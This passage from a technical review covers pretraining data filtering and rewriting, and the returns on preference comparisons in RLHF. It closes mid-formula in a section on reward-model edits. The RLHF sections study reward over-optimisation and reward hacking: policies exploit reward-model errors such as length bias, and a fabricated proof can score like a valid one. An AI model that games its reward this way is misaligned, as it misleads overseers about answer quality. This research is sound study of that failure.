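As compute grows, the best filter keeps more of the text, even if no text has to be repeated. In the BETR experiments, keeping the top 3% of tokens was best at $10^{20}$ FLOPs and the top 10% at about $10^{22}$, and the top 30% was projected to be best at $10^{23}$. If the fitted curve holds, keeping all the tokens becomes best at about $4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOPs, but *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* warns that the curve may bend near 100%. The full corpus in these experiments was Nemotron-CC, which its makers had already cleaned and partly rewritten.

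Mohri and colleagues asked whether any filter would help a developer with unlimited compute. They drew random samples of raw Common Crawl, from 670 million to 10 billion tokens, and trained models of 15 million to 7 billion parameters. They filtered these same samples, so each filtered dataset contained less text than the original. For each dataset, they searched for the combination of model size, number of passes through the data and strength of weight decay that gave the lowest loss. They averaged the loss over three collections of held-out text: general English web pages, educational web pages, and textbook-style articles written by a model.

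On the 670-million-token sample, raw text was the worst choice at low compute. The smallest model did better with any of the four looser filters than with raw text, even after 100 billion tokens of training, or about 150 passes. But for models with at least 330 million parameters, raw text beat all five filtered versions after enough passes. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on raw text reached the lowest loss, 3.37, and the trend suggested that a larger model would do better still.

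The full DCLM-Baseline filter leaves only 14 million tokens of this sample, which may be too few to train a useful model. The team therefore tested it with 100 million filtered tokens, more than RefinedWeb had, and the results were still worse than with raw text.

Larger samples of raw text take much longer to pull ahead. With a 1-billion-parameter model, raw text overtook RefinedWeb after the following amounts of training:

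| Raw sample | Passes needed | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|
| 670 million tokens | about 1 | 0.7 billion |
| 2 billion tokens | about 3 | 6 billion |
| 10 billion tokens | about 10 | 100 billion |

A sample 15 times as large needed about 150 times as much training. Larger models needed fewer passes, while an 80-million-parameter model never reached the crossing on the largest sample.

To find out how bad the extra text could be, the team added either random strings of letters, arranged like words in a sentence, or additional web pages with their words shuffled. Every amount of either made the smallest model worse. The random strings did less harm as models grew, and a small amount even helped slightly, perhaps by discouraging memorisation. The shuffled pages became useful as models grew. At 330 million parameters, models trained on them overtook the model trained on the untouched sample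 after about 11 billion tokens. Only the model given the largest amount, eight times the size of the sample, had not done so, and it was still improving when training stopped.

Shuffled text can help because it still shows which words belong together. A shuffled page about France will still contain "Paris". A large model can apparently detect from the first few words that a page is scrambled, and keep what it learns there from worsening its predictions for normal text. Consistent with this, the advantage vanished on the first token of a document, where there are no earlier words to indicate whether the page is scrambled. Mohri and colleagues also proved a version of this for a very simple linear model. If good and bad text have clearly different inputs, the bad text interferes only when the model is too small to represent both.

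The argument doesn't cover false statements in normal-looking prose. Enough pages that list Copenhagen as the capital of France should teach any model the wrong answer. The team searched the crawl for pages related to exam questions in four subjects and used GPT-5 mini to judge whether each page supported or contradicted the right answer. Supporting pages outnumbered contradicting ones by more than ten to one. This result is reassuring but narrow, because the subjects had unusually distinctive keywords.

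Finally, the team estimated how much compute it would take for training on the whole 240-trillion-token crawl to beat training on its RefinedWeb version. The estimate was near $10^{30}$ FLOPs both with training fixed at 600 tokens per parameter and with four passes over the crawl. By the usual 6 × *N* × *D* rule, the first case corresponds to a model of about 17 trillion parameters trained for some 40 passes over the crawl, and the second to a model of about 170 trillion parameters. For comparison, DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters.

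The paper uses a 2025 source to put the largest pretraining runs at about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOPs, which is 2,000 times too small. Developers seldom publish their compute, and the largest runs may have grown since then, but a run ten times as large would still be 200 times too small. The paper also cites a forecast that runs will reach $10^{29}$ FLOPs by 2030.

The figure of $10^{30}$ is very uncertain. The largest sample was 24,000 times smaller than the crawl, and larger samples contain more duplicates, which add little. The estimate also compares the crawl with RefinedWeb. The stricter DCLM-Baseline might outperform the crawl for longer, or might run out of new text sooner. All the models were dense, and mixture-of-experts models may respond differently to low-quality text. Average loss also doesn't show which skills improved. Results on three sets of easy test questions showed the same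 trend but were noisy, and the models were too small to attempt hard questions. Nobody has checked whether the advantage would remain after SFT and reinforcement learning.

The filters remove more than 70% of the crawl because it fails the English test, and the three test collections are also in English. Much of the text removed this way is not low quality for a model meant to serve speakers of Japanese or Swahili.

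### Rewriting text with a model

A developer can have a language model rewrite a page, for example as an encyclopedia article or a list of questions and answers, instead of discarding a mediocre page or repeating a good one. This is already common. Rewrites make up 1.9 trillion of the 6.3 trillion tokens in Nemotron-CC, with the best pages rewritten in five styles and the worst in one. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) describes a typical procedure, in which a model writes several Wikipedia-style versions of each page and developers mix these with the originals in a chosen proportion for training. The versions averaged 708 tokens, compared with 1,243 for the original pages.

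Rewriting takes compute that could have gone into training. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, counted both costs:

$$C = 6ND + 4 N_r R D$$

The first term is the usual training compute. In the second, *R* is the share of training tokens that are rewrites and *N*ᵣ is the size of the model that writes them. The formula assumes that a rewrite is as long as its source. If a 1.7-billion-parameter model rewrites text for a 22-billion-parameter one, rewriting a token adds about 5% to the compute needed to train on it. If the same model rewrites text for a 200-million-parameter one, rewriting a token takes nearly six times as much compute as training on it.

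Mainly for that reason, the best share of rewrites grew with training compute. When fresh natural text was plentiful, it rose from under 10% at $3 \times 10^{18}$ FLOPs to 32% at $10^{22}$. The team predicted the 32% figure from runs with at most a thirtieth of the compute, then trained a 22-billion-parameter model to check it. The model's loss was within 1.1% of the forecast and lower than with no rewrites, half rewrites or only rewrites. In bits per byte of text, a measure that doesn't depend on the tokenizer, its loss was 0.983, against 1.061 for natural text alone.

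Much of that gain came from a few kinds of text. Computer code accounted for a third of it, while the rewrites made no difference on one standard collection of English web pages. The natural text in this experiment contained little code, but the rewriting model had learned from a lot of it, so the rewrites added knowledge that the corpus lacked. For code and mathematics, the best share of rewrites reached 100%. The new model could still surpass the rewriter on some text. With about a tenth of the rewriter's training compute, it had a lower loss on 10 of 16 kinds of text, though its average loss was slightly higher.

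Roberts and colleagues then removed most of the outside knowledge. They trained a rewriter for one pass on a fixed corpus of 5 billion tokens and showed it only 1,000 examples of rewrites by a stronger model. They then added its rewrites to the training data of a new model of the same size. At every size from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, the new model reached a lower loss than the best model trained on natural text alone, which began to overfit after about three passes. For the largest model, the best share of rewrites in the training data rose from 13% with a training budget equal to 3 passes over the corpus to 71% with a budget equal to 24 passes. On question-answering tests, models trained on natural text did better up to a budget of about 6 passes.

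The only facts a rewriter can add to a corpus are those it learned in its own training. But a model evidently learns more from different wordings of a fact than from rereading the same wording. The benefit depends on the starting text, and rewriting helped less with DCLM pages, which had already passed a good filter. The cost formula doesn't include training the rewriter.

### Which budgets favour quality

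Whether to filter strictly depends mostly on how many times the model would have to train on the text that remains. DCLM-Baseline has 3.8 trillion tokens. A 15-trillion-token run would require about four passes through it, which the repetition formula of Muennighoff and colleagues equates to 14 trillion fresh tokens. A 33-trillion-token run, as long as DeepSeek-V4-Pro's, would require almost nine passes, equivalent to about 27 trillion fresh tokens. A looser filter, about as strict as RefinedWeb's, could supply nearly all 33 trillion tokens without repetition, so the stricter corpus is better for a run of that length if each of its tokens is worth at least 1.2 looser ones.

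For general English text, strict filtering is probably still better than quantity, even in a run of 33 trillion tokens. The Apple results imply that DCLM-Baseline needs about 2.6 times less compute than RefinedWeb for the same test scores, or about 1.6 times fewer tokens at Chinchilla proportions. The margin is thin at 33 trillion tokens, and longer runs would narrow it further. The Apple team measured the saving in much smaller runs, and it should shrink as compute grows. A developer with a very large mixture-of-experts model has another reason to loosen the filter, since such models tolerate less repetition.

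The case for favoring quality over quantity is clearest for small models. They lack the capacity to absorb bad text, and even a trillion-token run can draw almost entirely on the top fifth of a large crawl. Quantity becomes more important much sooner in a specialist field or a language with little text, where a strict filter may leave only tens of millions of tokens. Developers then do better to keep more of the available text, mix it with general text, and train on it perhaps 15 or 20 times. If compute is left over, rewriting that text is likely to help more than repeating it again.

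## How much more preference comparisons buy

A developer who has enough text can spend additional money on preference comparisons instead. With more comparisons, the reward model predicts annotators' choices better, and the policy can move further from its starting point before the reward model's errors make its outputs worse. The return therefore depends on two separate choices: how many comparisons to collect and how hard to optimise the policy against the reward model.

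### Why a policy outruns its reward model

OpenAI found the problem in an early experiment on summaries of Reddit posts. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained several policies against one reward model, with KL penalties of different strengths, and asked people to compare the resulting summaries with ones the original posters had written. Light optimisation produced summaries that people liked better. With heavier optimisation, their approval levelled off and then fell, although the reward model predicted that it would keep rising.

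Random error explains part of this. Suppose the reward model's score is the true quality of an answer plus some noise. A policy that searches for high scores will find good answers, but it will also find mediocre answers whose noise happens to be positive. If quality and noise vary by the same amount, an answer that scores two points above average is really only one point better. In general, with bell-shaped quality and noise, the real share of the gain is

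$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

Noise of this kind makes the gain smaller but can't turn it into a loss. Quality falls only if the errors get worse as the policy moves away from its starting point, as can happen with a bias toward length. Stiennon and colleagues asked annotators to improve summaries with small edits. When the edit made a summary shorter, other people preferred the improved version 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time. This bias does little harm among ordinary answers, because longer ones often do contain more of what the reader wants. But a policy optimized against the reward model will keep adding words after they stop helping, and the reward model was trained on few comparisons of such bloated answers that could have corrected the bias.

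*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), attributes reward hacking to compression. A reward model must reduce truthfulness, tone, safety and everything else people care about to one number. Very different answers, such as a valid proof and a fabricated one, can then receive the same score, and training favours whichever is easier to produce.

### The rise and fall of quality

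Measuring over-optimisation properly requires knowing the true quality of many answers at many stages of training, and human judgments on that scale would be very expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead treated the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth, and called it the "gold" reward model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train smaller reward models, the proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and measured how the gold score changed. Because the gold model stood in for human judges, all of these results concern simulated preferences.

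They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other, best-of-*n* sampling, involves no training of the policy: it writes *n* answers to a prompt, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Picking in this way still changes the distribution of answers, and the conventional figure for the KL divergence from the original policy is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

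The KL divergence is 1.4 nats (units based on natural logarithms) for best-of-10 and 5.9 nats for best-of-1,000. Each tenfold increase in samples eventually adds about 2.3 nats.

With *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, two simple curves fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The score starts at zero, the average of the untouched policy. The coefficient α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how fast the reward model's errors catch up. Both coefficients depend on the reward model, and each method of optimisation has its own pair. (The second curve breaks down very close to zero, where its slope is infinite.)

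The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α/2β, where the gain is α²/4β. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, quality peaks at *d* = 2, or 4 nats (roughly best-of-150), with a gain of 1. At 16 nats the gain has vanished, and beyond that the answers are worse than those of the original policy. If a better reward model halves β, the peak gain doubles, but a developer must optimise harder to get all of it, because the peak moves to 16 nats, which best-of-*n* would need about 24 million samples per prompt to reach.

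Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it still fit when they tested it with up to 60,000. Larger proxies did better in a regular way. For reinforcement learning, the team could keep α the same for all proxy sizes and explain the differences by β alone.

The effect of adding comparisons did not follow such a simple rule. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Above that, more comparisons always helped, and larger proxies generally improved faster. Surprisingly, larger proxies needed just as many comparisons as smaller ones before they began to improve on guessing. The team warned that this might be specific to their set-up, since it contradicted other results within OpenAI.

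In one side experiment, training a proxy reward model for four passes over the same comparisons did not improve the gold score, whereas one pass over four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. In pretraining, by contrast, four passes over the same text are nearly as good as one pass over four times as much. A developer who runs short of comparisons evidently can't make up the shortfall by repeating them, at least with this kind of reward model.

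A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than a 1.2-billion-parameter one but gained less from optimisation against the same proxy. This suggests that a bigger pretrained model already provides some of what feedback adds, though the team tested only these two sizes. Both policies exploited the proxy to about the same degree. The larger one's gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between the proxy and gold scores.

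The KL penalty gave little protection. A stronger penalty made the policy stop earlier along the same curve, but no setting raised the curve, so the developer could have got the same result by ending the run sooner. Gao and colleagues thought this finding might depend on their training settings.

KL divergence also isn't comparable across methods. Reinforcement learning needed far more of it than best-of-*n* did for the same improvement, because training changes many things about the answers that don't affect the score. When the results were plotted against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

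Quality also rises and then falls under DPO, even though DPO has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) fitted the curve used for reinforcement learning to DPO and two related methods, measuring quality by win rates as judged by GPT-4. When they allowed the policy to move far from its starting point, its quality often peaked after a quarter of one pass through the comparisons.

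Collecting fresh comparisons on the policy's latest answers reduces over-optimisation, but in simulations by Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, 2025), the gains levelled off after about three rounds and a little over-optimisation remained.

### A ceiling on what comparisons can buy

Gao and colleagues left open how the best achievable quality depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived an answer from a simplified model. If *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence that the developer allows, the gain grows roughly as

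$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

Whichever of the two budgets is smaller sets the limit, and increasing the other does nothing.

The model imagines a huge pool of possible answers. Each has a true quality drawn at random from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A prompt makes some of the answers relevant, and *p* is the probability that it does so for any given answer. In other words, *p* is the share of the pool that could answer a given prompt. If *p* is large, different prompts have many answers in common, so a comparison collected for one prompt is useful for others. If *p* is tiny, nearly every comparison is wasted on answers that the next prompt doesn't call for. The original policy picks among the relevant answers with no knowledge of their quality, so its average is μ. The trained policy sees the comparisons first. Aouad and colleagues proved that its average gain Δ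 over μ obeys

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The proof has two halves, one for each budget, and they end in the same piece of algebra.

Take the divergence budget first. A standard inequality from information theory limits how much the average of any quantity *f* can change when one distribution replaces another. Its average under the new distribution is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of $e^f$ under the old one. Let *f* be *t*(*R* − μ), where *R* is the quality of the chosen answer and *t* is any positive number. Under the original policy *R* is just a random draw from the bell curve, and the logarithm is at most *t*²σ²/2. The inequality becomes

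$$t\Delta \le K + \frac{t^2\sigma^2}{2}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

This is true for every *t*, so the tightest limit comes from the *t* that minimizes the right-hand side, √(2*K*)/σ, which gives Δ ≤ σ√(2*K*). The best-of-*n* method makes this result plausible. Its *K* is about log *n* nats, so the limit is about σ√(2 log *n*), which is also roughly how far the best of *n* draws from a bell curve lies above the mean.

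For the comparisons, the argument starts from a count. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different answers. About every other answer the policy has learned nothing, so choosing one of those yields μ on average. The policy therefore can't do better than always to choose the best answer that is both relevant and among those compared, and on average there are at most 2*pM* of these. Let *Z* be that best answer's lead over μ, or zero if no such answer beats μ. The maximum of several numbers is never greater than their sum when all are positive, which means that $e^{tZ}$ is at most 1 plus the sum of $e^{t(R_i-\mu)}$ over the candidates. The average of that sum is at most 2*pM* times $e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$, and so

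$$t\Delta \le \log(1+2pM) + \frac{t^2\sigma^2}{2}$$

This is the earlier inequality with *K* replaced by log(1 + 2*pM*). Choosing the best *t* as before gives Δ ≤ σ√(2 log(1 + 2*pM*)). Neither half of the argument depends on how developers use the comparisons, so the limit holds however they fit the reward model.

A developer can get close to this limit. Aouad and colleagues showed that a developer could take about √(2*M*) answers and compare every pair to obtain a complete ranking. The logarithm of √*M* is half the logarithm of *M*, so for large budgets the limit is at most about 1.4 times the gain from this method. Noisy Bradley-Terry labels don't change the rate of growth, because an answer that takes part in many comparisons still wins about as often as its quality predicts.

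The table shows the ceiling for different numbers of relevant comparisons, *pM*. The third column shows how many samples best-of-*n* needs to have enough divergence to match that ceiling.

| Relevant comparisons (*pM*) | Ceiling from comparisons | Samples needed to match it | Overall cap with best-of-1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.9σ | 5,400 | 3.4σ |
| 10,000 | 4.5σ | 54,000 | 3.4σ |
| 100,000 | 4.9σ | 540,000 | 3.4σ |
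| 1,000,000 | 5.4σ | 5.4 million | 3.4σ |

A thousand times as many comparisons lift the ceiling from 3.9σ to 5.4σ, or by less than 40%. A developer who uses best-of-1,000 gets none of this. The method spends 5.9 nats, and σ√(2 × 5.9) is about 3.4σ however good the reward model is. That cap already applies once *pM* exceeds about 180. (A flawless judge picking the best of 1,000 random answers would in fact gain 3.24σ on average, so the cap is close to the truth.)

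The two budgets should therefore grow together. Aouad and colleagues advise setting *K* in line with log(*pM*), which means allowing about 2.3 more nats each time the number of comparisons rises tenfold. If *K* grows more slowly, the developer has paid for labels that the policy can't use. If *K* grows faster, the extra divergence neither helps nor harms in the mathematical model, because it assumes a reward model that draws exactly the right conclusions from the comparisons. Real reward models don't, and the curves of Gao and colleagues indicate that the extra divergence then does harm.

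Per doubling of data, the return on preference comparisons diminishes more slowly than the return on pretraining text. Starting from *pM* = 1,000, one doubling of comparisons raises the ceiling by 0.17σ, and each further doubling adds about 4% less than the one before. In principle, the ceiling never stops rising. For text, the published fit of the Chinchilla law has each doubling adding about 18% less than the last, and the loss approaches a floor. The two returns are measured in unrelated units, however, and doubling the comparisons doubles the human work. Stiennon and colleagues needed thousands of hours of labelling for about 65,000 comparisons. Ten times as many would take tens of thousands of hours and raise the ceiling by roughly half a σ, whether *p* is 1 or 0.01.

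### From 600 to 300,000 simulated comparisons

Aouad and colleagues tested the law in a larger version of the 2022 experiment. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the labels and the measure of true quality, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. The prompts came from a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and about a third were on coding. For each of 1,000 prompts, a 4-billion-parameter model wrote 600 answers, which the team paired into 300 comparisons. The smallest training set had 600 comparisons from two prompts, and the largest had all 300,000.

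For 128 other prompts the same model wrote 8,192 answers each. The team tried best-of-*n* with *n* up to that number and recorded the highest true quality that each proxy reached on the way. Four formulas competed to explain how this peak depended on *M*. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, the share of the variation that each accounted for (*R*²) was as follows:

| Formula | Clean labels | Noisy labels |
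|---|---|---|
| √(log *M*) | 0.992 | 0.951 |
| log *M* | 0.990 | 0.954 |
| √*M* | 0.803 | 0.775 |
| *M* | 0.571 | 0.537 |

About a third of the noisy labels were wrong, judged by the gold scores. The peak still grew in much the same way, which is encouraging for anyone whose human annotators often disagree.

The experiment clearly rules out growth in proportion to *M* or √*M*, but it is much less decisive between the two best formulas, log *M* and √(log *M*). √(log *M*) fit significantly better for the two larger proxies with clean labels, but the two formulas were nearly tied for the smallest proxy, and log *M* was slightly ahead when the labels were noisy. They are hard to tell apart because log *M* only doubles between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Their predictions diverge at larger *M*. If a developer went from 300,000 comparisons to 30 million, √(log *M*) predicts another 59% of the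 gain seen over the whole experiment, and log *M* predicts 74%.

The bell curve is another simplification. The team plotted the gold scores for four of the test prompts, and all four distributions had a longer tail of bad answers than of good ones. The law still fitted well, so it may not depend much on the scores following a bell curve.

The team did not train a policy in this experiment. Besides best-of-*n*, they tried reweighting the 8,192 stored answers by $e^{r/\beta}$, the exact solution of the RLHF objective, and found the same pattern. Reinforcement learning changes the policy step by step and uses divergence less efficiently, so the results provide little direct evidence about full-scale RLHF runs. The team also added comparisons only by adding new prompts, with 300 pairs each. Collecting more comparisons on the same prompts could bring a smaller return.

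The biggest limitation is that a model supplied the labels. There is less evidence from human labels, but in the summarisation experiment, Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models on 8,000 to 64,000 human comparisons. Each doubling of the data made the models about 1.1 percentage points more accurate at predicting people's choices, while doubling the size of the reward model added 1.8 points. The gain from data is again logarithmic, though it is in the reward model's accuracy rather than the quality of the policy's answers. Accuracy is also limited by disagreement between people, who differed about which summary was better in roughly a quarter to a third of cases. The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model trained on all the data was approaching the accuracy of a single person.

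### Fifteen million forum votes

People have already made millions of comparisons for free by voting on answers in online forums. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues at Alibaba and Fudan University (2025) used these votes to train reward models on far more comparisons than any annotation contract could supply. They built 15 million comparisons from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, by pairing two answers to the same question that had received different numbers of votes. Votes from Reddit and Quora were much less useful in a trial with 800,000 pairs from each source. The researchers trained models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters for one pass over the Stack Exchange pairs and tested them on comparisons from elsewhere.

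Scale helped a great deal on some of the tests. In one group, the worse answer contained a deliberate flaw, such as a factual error or a drift away from the question. On these tests, the loss fell as a power law for models of every size. A second group had answers that were objectively right or wrong, in subjects like mathematics and programming. The 72-billion-parameter model improved steadily on all of these tests. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on two and got worse on some of the harder ones, and the smallest model did not improve on any.

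The third group consisted of subjective preferences: votes by users of Chatbot Arena (a site where people compare two chatbots), ratings by trained annotators, and choices made by GPT-4. More forum votes didn't help here. The loss soon levelled off or even rose, whatever the size of the model.

Wang and colleagues attribute part of this to style. Early in training, the models relied heavily on length, picking the voters' favourite 82% of the time when it was the longer answer but only 57% of the time when it was the shorter one. With more training, the second figure rose and the first stayed about the same, so the models were learning to rely less on length. Many of the people and models whose judgements the subjective tests used still favoured long, heavily formatted answers, so a reward model that no longer shared this preference lost marks. After the researchers corrected for style, the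 72-billion-parameter model generally did better than the 7-billion one. But even with the correction, extra training didn't improve results on the subjective tests, and the researchers left the reason as an open question.

The best number of training pairs depended on the test. The team had its reward models pick the best of 256 answers to questions from two chatbot tests that use a language model as the judge. The 72-billion-parameter model's choices scored best on Alpaca Eval after 600,000 pairs, but kept improving on Arena Hard up to 10 million. Arena Hard's instructions to the judge favor concise answers, whereas Alpaca Eval's ask only which answer a person would like best, and Alpaca Eval's raw scores closely followed answer length.

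This result is compatible with the law of Aouad and colleagues because the two cover different situations. In the simulations, one model both supplied the labels and graded the outcome, so every additional comparison brought the proxy closer to the grader. Stack Exchange and Chatbot Arena, however, have different voters. The two groups probably agree on a good deal, and a reward model learns most of what they share from the first million or so pairs, while later pairs mostly teach it preferences specific to Stack Exchange voters. If so, the square-root-log curve describes the return on comparisons from the people a developer wants to please, and comparisons from anyone else stop helping sooner. The two groups have less room to differ when an answer is simply right or wrong, which would explain why scores on those tests kept improving.

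Cheap forum votes can still make expensive comparisons more useful. Wang and colleagues trained the 72-billion-parameter model on three ordinary preference datasets, with and without the forum training first. The table shows how often the resulting models agreed with Chatbot Arena voters and how often they picked the correct solution to a mathematics problem. Both figures include the correction for style.

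| Further training | Arena voters, without forum votes | Arena voters, with forum votes | Mathematics, without forum votes | Mathematics, with forum votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 pairs (HelpSteer2) | 64.8% | 66.7% | 69.9% | 77.2% |
| 100,000 pairs (UltraFeedback) | 65.1% | 66.9% | 72.8% | 78.2% |
| 800,000 pairs (RLHFlow) | 68.1% | 68.9% | 79.4% | 83.0% |

The datasets differ in more than size, so comparing the rows doesn't isolate the effect of size. Still, a hundredfold increase in pairs brought the model only about three points closer to Arena voters. The forum votes added most where the other dataset was small. In mathematics, 7,000 carefully labelled pairs combined with the forum votes were almost as good as 800,000 pairs without them.

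### Better labels or more of them

HelpSteer2's 7,000 pairs came from trained annotators, and this small set did well enough to raise the question of whether developers should pay for better comparisons before paying for more. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, collected 40 million public comparisons, many labeled by language models. In an early trial, they added 12 million of these, uncurated, to a reward model's training data. The resulting model did no better than the one they had started with.

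They then cleaned the data. Annotators checked a small portion by hand, and language models checked a larger portion using the annotators' decisions as examples. Reward models trained on the results sorted the remaining millions of pairs. With this mixture of human and simulated preferences, scores kept rising as the data grew. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on about 290,000 of the cleaned pairs outscored the best earlier open one, which had 70 billion parameters. Some of the rejected pairs were also useful after the team swapped their "better" and "worse" labels.

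In the formula, *M* counts only comparisons that carry information about quality, so a raw total can badly overstate it. Random mistakes alone should be tolerable, since the simulated reward models still performed well when a third of the labels were wrong. Mistakes that all point the same way, such as those caused by a shared preference for long answers, don't cancel out, and adding more of them strengthens the reward model's bias.

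The Skywork team also compared three ways of using the same annotators on similar sets of pairs. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the reward model's average test score by 0.4 points. Adding notes on what a good answer to that prompt should contain increased the gain to 1.1 points. With a full set of rules, a search engine for checking facts and a language model for running code, the gain was 3.2 points, eight times that from unaided judgment. Labelling pairs this carefully must take longer, but the team didn't report how much longer. The scores also come from tests of reward models, which don't always predict how good a policy will be. But on a logarithmic curve, getting eight times the gain from unaided labels would take vastly more than eight times as many, so careful labelling could be worthwhile even if each comparison took much longer.

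## What happened when RLHF was scaled up

Aouad and colleagues tested their law for preference comparisons on stored answers, without training a policy. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, published the first systematic test of full RLHF runs in *Does RLHF Scale?*. They trained more than 20 models from Zhipu's GLM family, with policies and reward models of 9 to 200 billion parameters, and concluded that RLHF scales less efficiently than pretraining.

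The reward models learned from both preference comparisons for chat and labels marking solutions to maths and programming problems as right or wrong. About 40% of the data was chat, 30% maths and 30% code. During policy training the reward model supplied every score, even for maths, so the results come from a setup somewhere between ordinary RLHF and training with verifiable rewards.

### Small gains from larger runs

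In the main experiment, the team started from a 9-billion-parameter SFT model and varied the reward model's size and the number of answers the policy generated per prompt (from 1 to 16). The number of updates stayed the same, so a run with 16 answers per prompt generated and scored four times as many answers as a run with four. The average below covers MATH (competition problems), GSM8K (school word problems), GPQA (graduate-level science questions), LiveCodeBench (programming) and MMLU.

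| Training with PPO | Average | MATH | LiveCodeBench | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 50.7 | 48.2 | 21.0 | 71.4 |
| 9B reward model, 4 answers | 52.3 | 51.4 | 24.0 | 71.0 |
| 9B reward model, 16 answers | 53.0 | 52.8 | 24.3 | 71.1 |
| 32B reward model, 4 answers | 53.5 | 53.5 | 24.3 | 70.4 |
| 32B reward model, 16 answers | 53.6 | 53.3 | 25.0 | 69.4 |

With the larger reward model, four answers per prompt raised the average by 2.8 points, and going from four to sixteen added only 0.1. The average slightly understates the benefit of sixteen answers because it includes MMLU, which mostly tests knowledge from pretraining and where scores fell. Without MMLU, the average rose from 45.6 to 49.2 with four answers and to 49.6 with sixteen. The extra 0.4 points is still a small gain for four times the sampling. Extra answers reduce the randomness in each update, but they can't correct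 a mistake that the reward model makes every time.

On AlignBench, a test of general chat, the larger reward model did worse than the smaller one, and scores dropped with 16 answers per prompt. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger model had fitted the noise in the preference data.

PPO and GRPO scored within about 0.3 points of each other in all four settings, though GRPO moved the policy further from its starting point and made its answers longer. The two methods are closely related, so a different kind of training might still do better. There was also some evidence that policy training left gains unused. When the same reward models picked the best of several answers from an untrained policy (best-of-*n*), scores on reasoning tests improved much more than they did after PPO. Best-of-*n* uses the reward model on every test question, whereas the trained policy gets one attempt without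 it, so part of this gap would probably remain even with a perfect training algorithm.

### Do larger models gain less?

The most discouraging result was that larger policies gained less from RLHF. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on MATH, GPQA and LiveCodeBench fell from 4.4 points for the 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9 points for the 200-billion-parameter one. Gains also shrank as the policy grew when the reward model had 200 billion parameters, so a reward model weaker than the policy can't fully explain the decline.

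Larger models may have had fewer mistakes left to correct. The 9-billion-parameter policy started with an average of 32% on these three tests, so a gain of 4.4 points removed about 6.5% of its errors. A gain of 1.9 points would remove the same share from a model that started at 71%. Hou and colleagues report only the gains of the larger policies, not their starting scores, so this explanation can't be checked. A starting average of 71% would be high, though, so having fewer mistakes to correct probably explains only part of the decline in gains.

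A later NVIDIA project gives the starting scores for two sizes. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Cascade*, used the same 72-billion-parameter reward model to train policies of 8 and 14 billion parameters that reason at length before answering:

| Test | 8B, before and after | 14B, before and after | Errors removed, 8B | Errors removed, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena Hard | 71.7 → 89.9 | 73.9 → 93.1 | 64% | 74% |
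| LiveCodeBench v6 | 56.7 → 67.3 | 63.1 → 72.3 | 24% | 25% |
| GPQA Diamond | 64.3 → 67.3 | 68.3 → 71.3 | 8% | 9% |
| AIME 2025 | 71.6 → 75.1 | 81.1 → 81.8 | 12% | 4% |

The larger policy eliminated at least as large a share of its remaining errors as the smaller one did on every test except AIME, a mathematics competition. The two sizes are too close together to establish what happens at 200 billion parameters, but the results show that a smaller gain in points does not necessarily mean RLHF is less effective.

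The large gains in programming are surprising because the RLHF prompts contained no maths or programming problems. The team attributes the gains mainly to shorter answers. The SFT model produced rambling, repetitive answers, and the reward model gave low scores to answers that never finished. RLHF was therefore correcting a fault that affected every subject. A model without this fault might gain much less from the same run.

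### Why the reward kept rising

Hou and colleagues also collected more than 200,000 prompts and tested the policy repeatedly as it trained on them. The reward rose steadily throughout, but scores on MATH and LiveCodeBench improved quickly at first and then hardly moved.

Over-optimisation is one explanation. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, measured how this happens with features such as headings and lists. They edited a reward model to value a feature more or less, then continued training the same policy. To a first approximation, the change in how often a feature *f* appears is

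$$\Delta s \approx \kappa\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}_x(f, \Delta r)\big]$$

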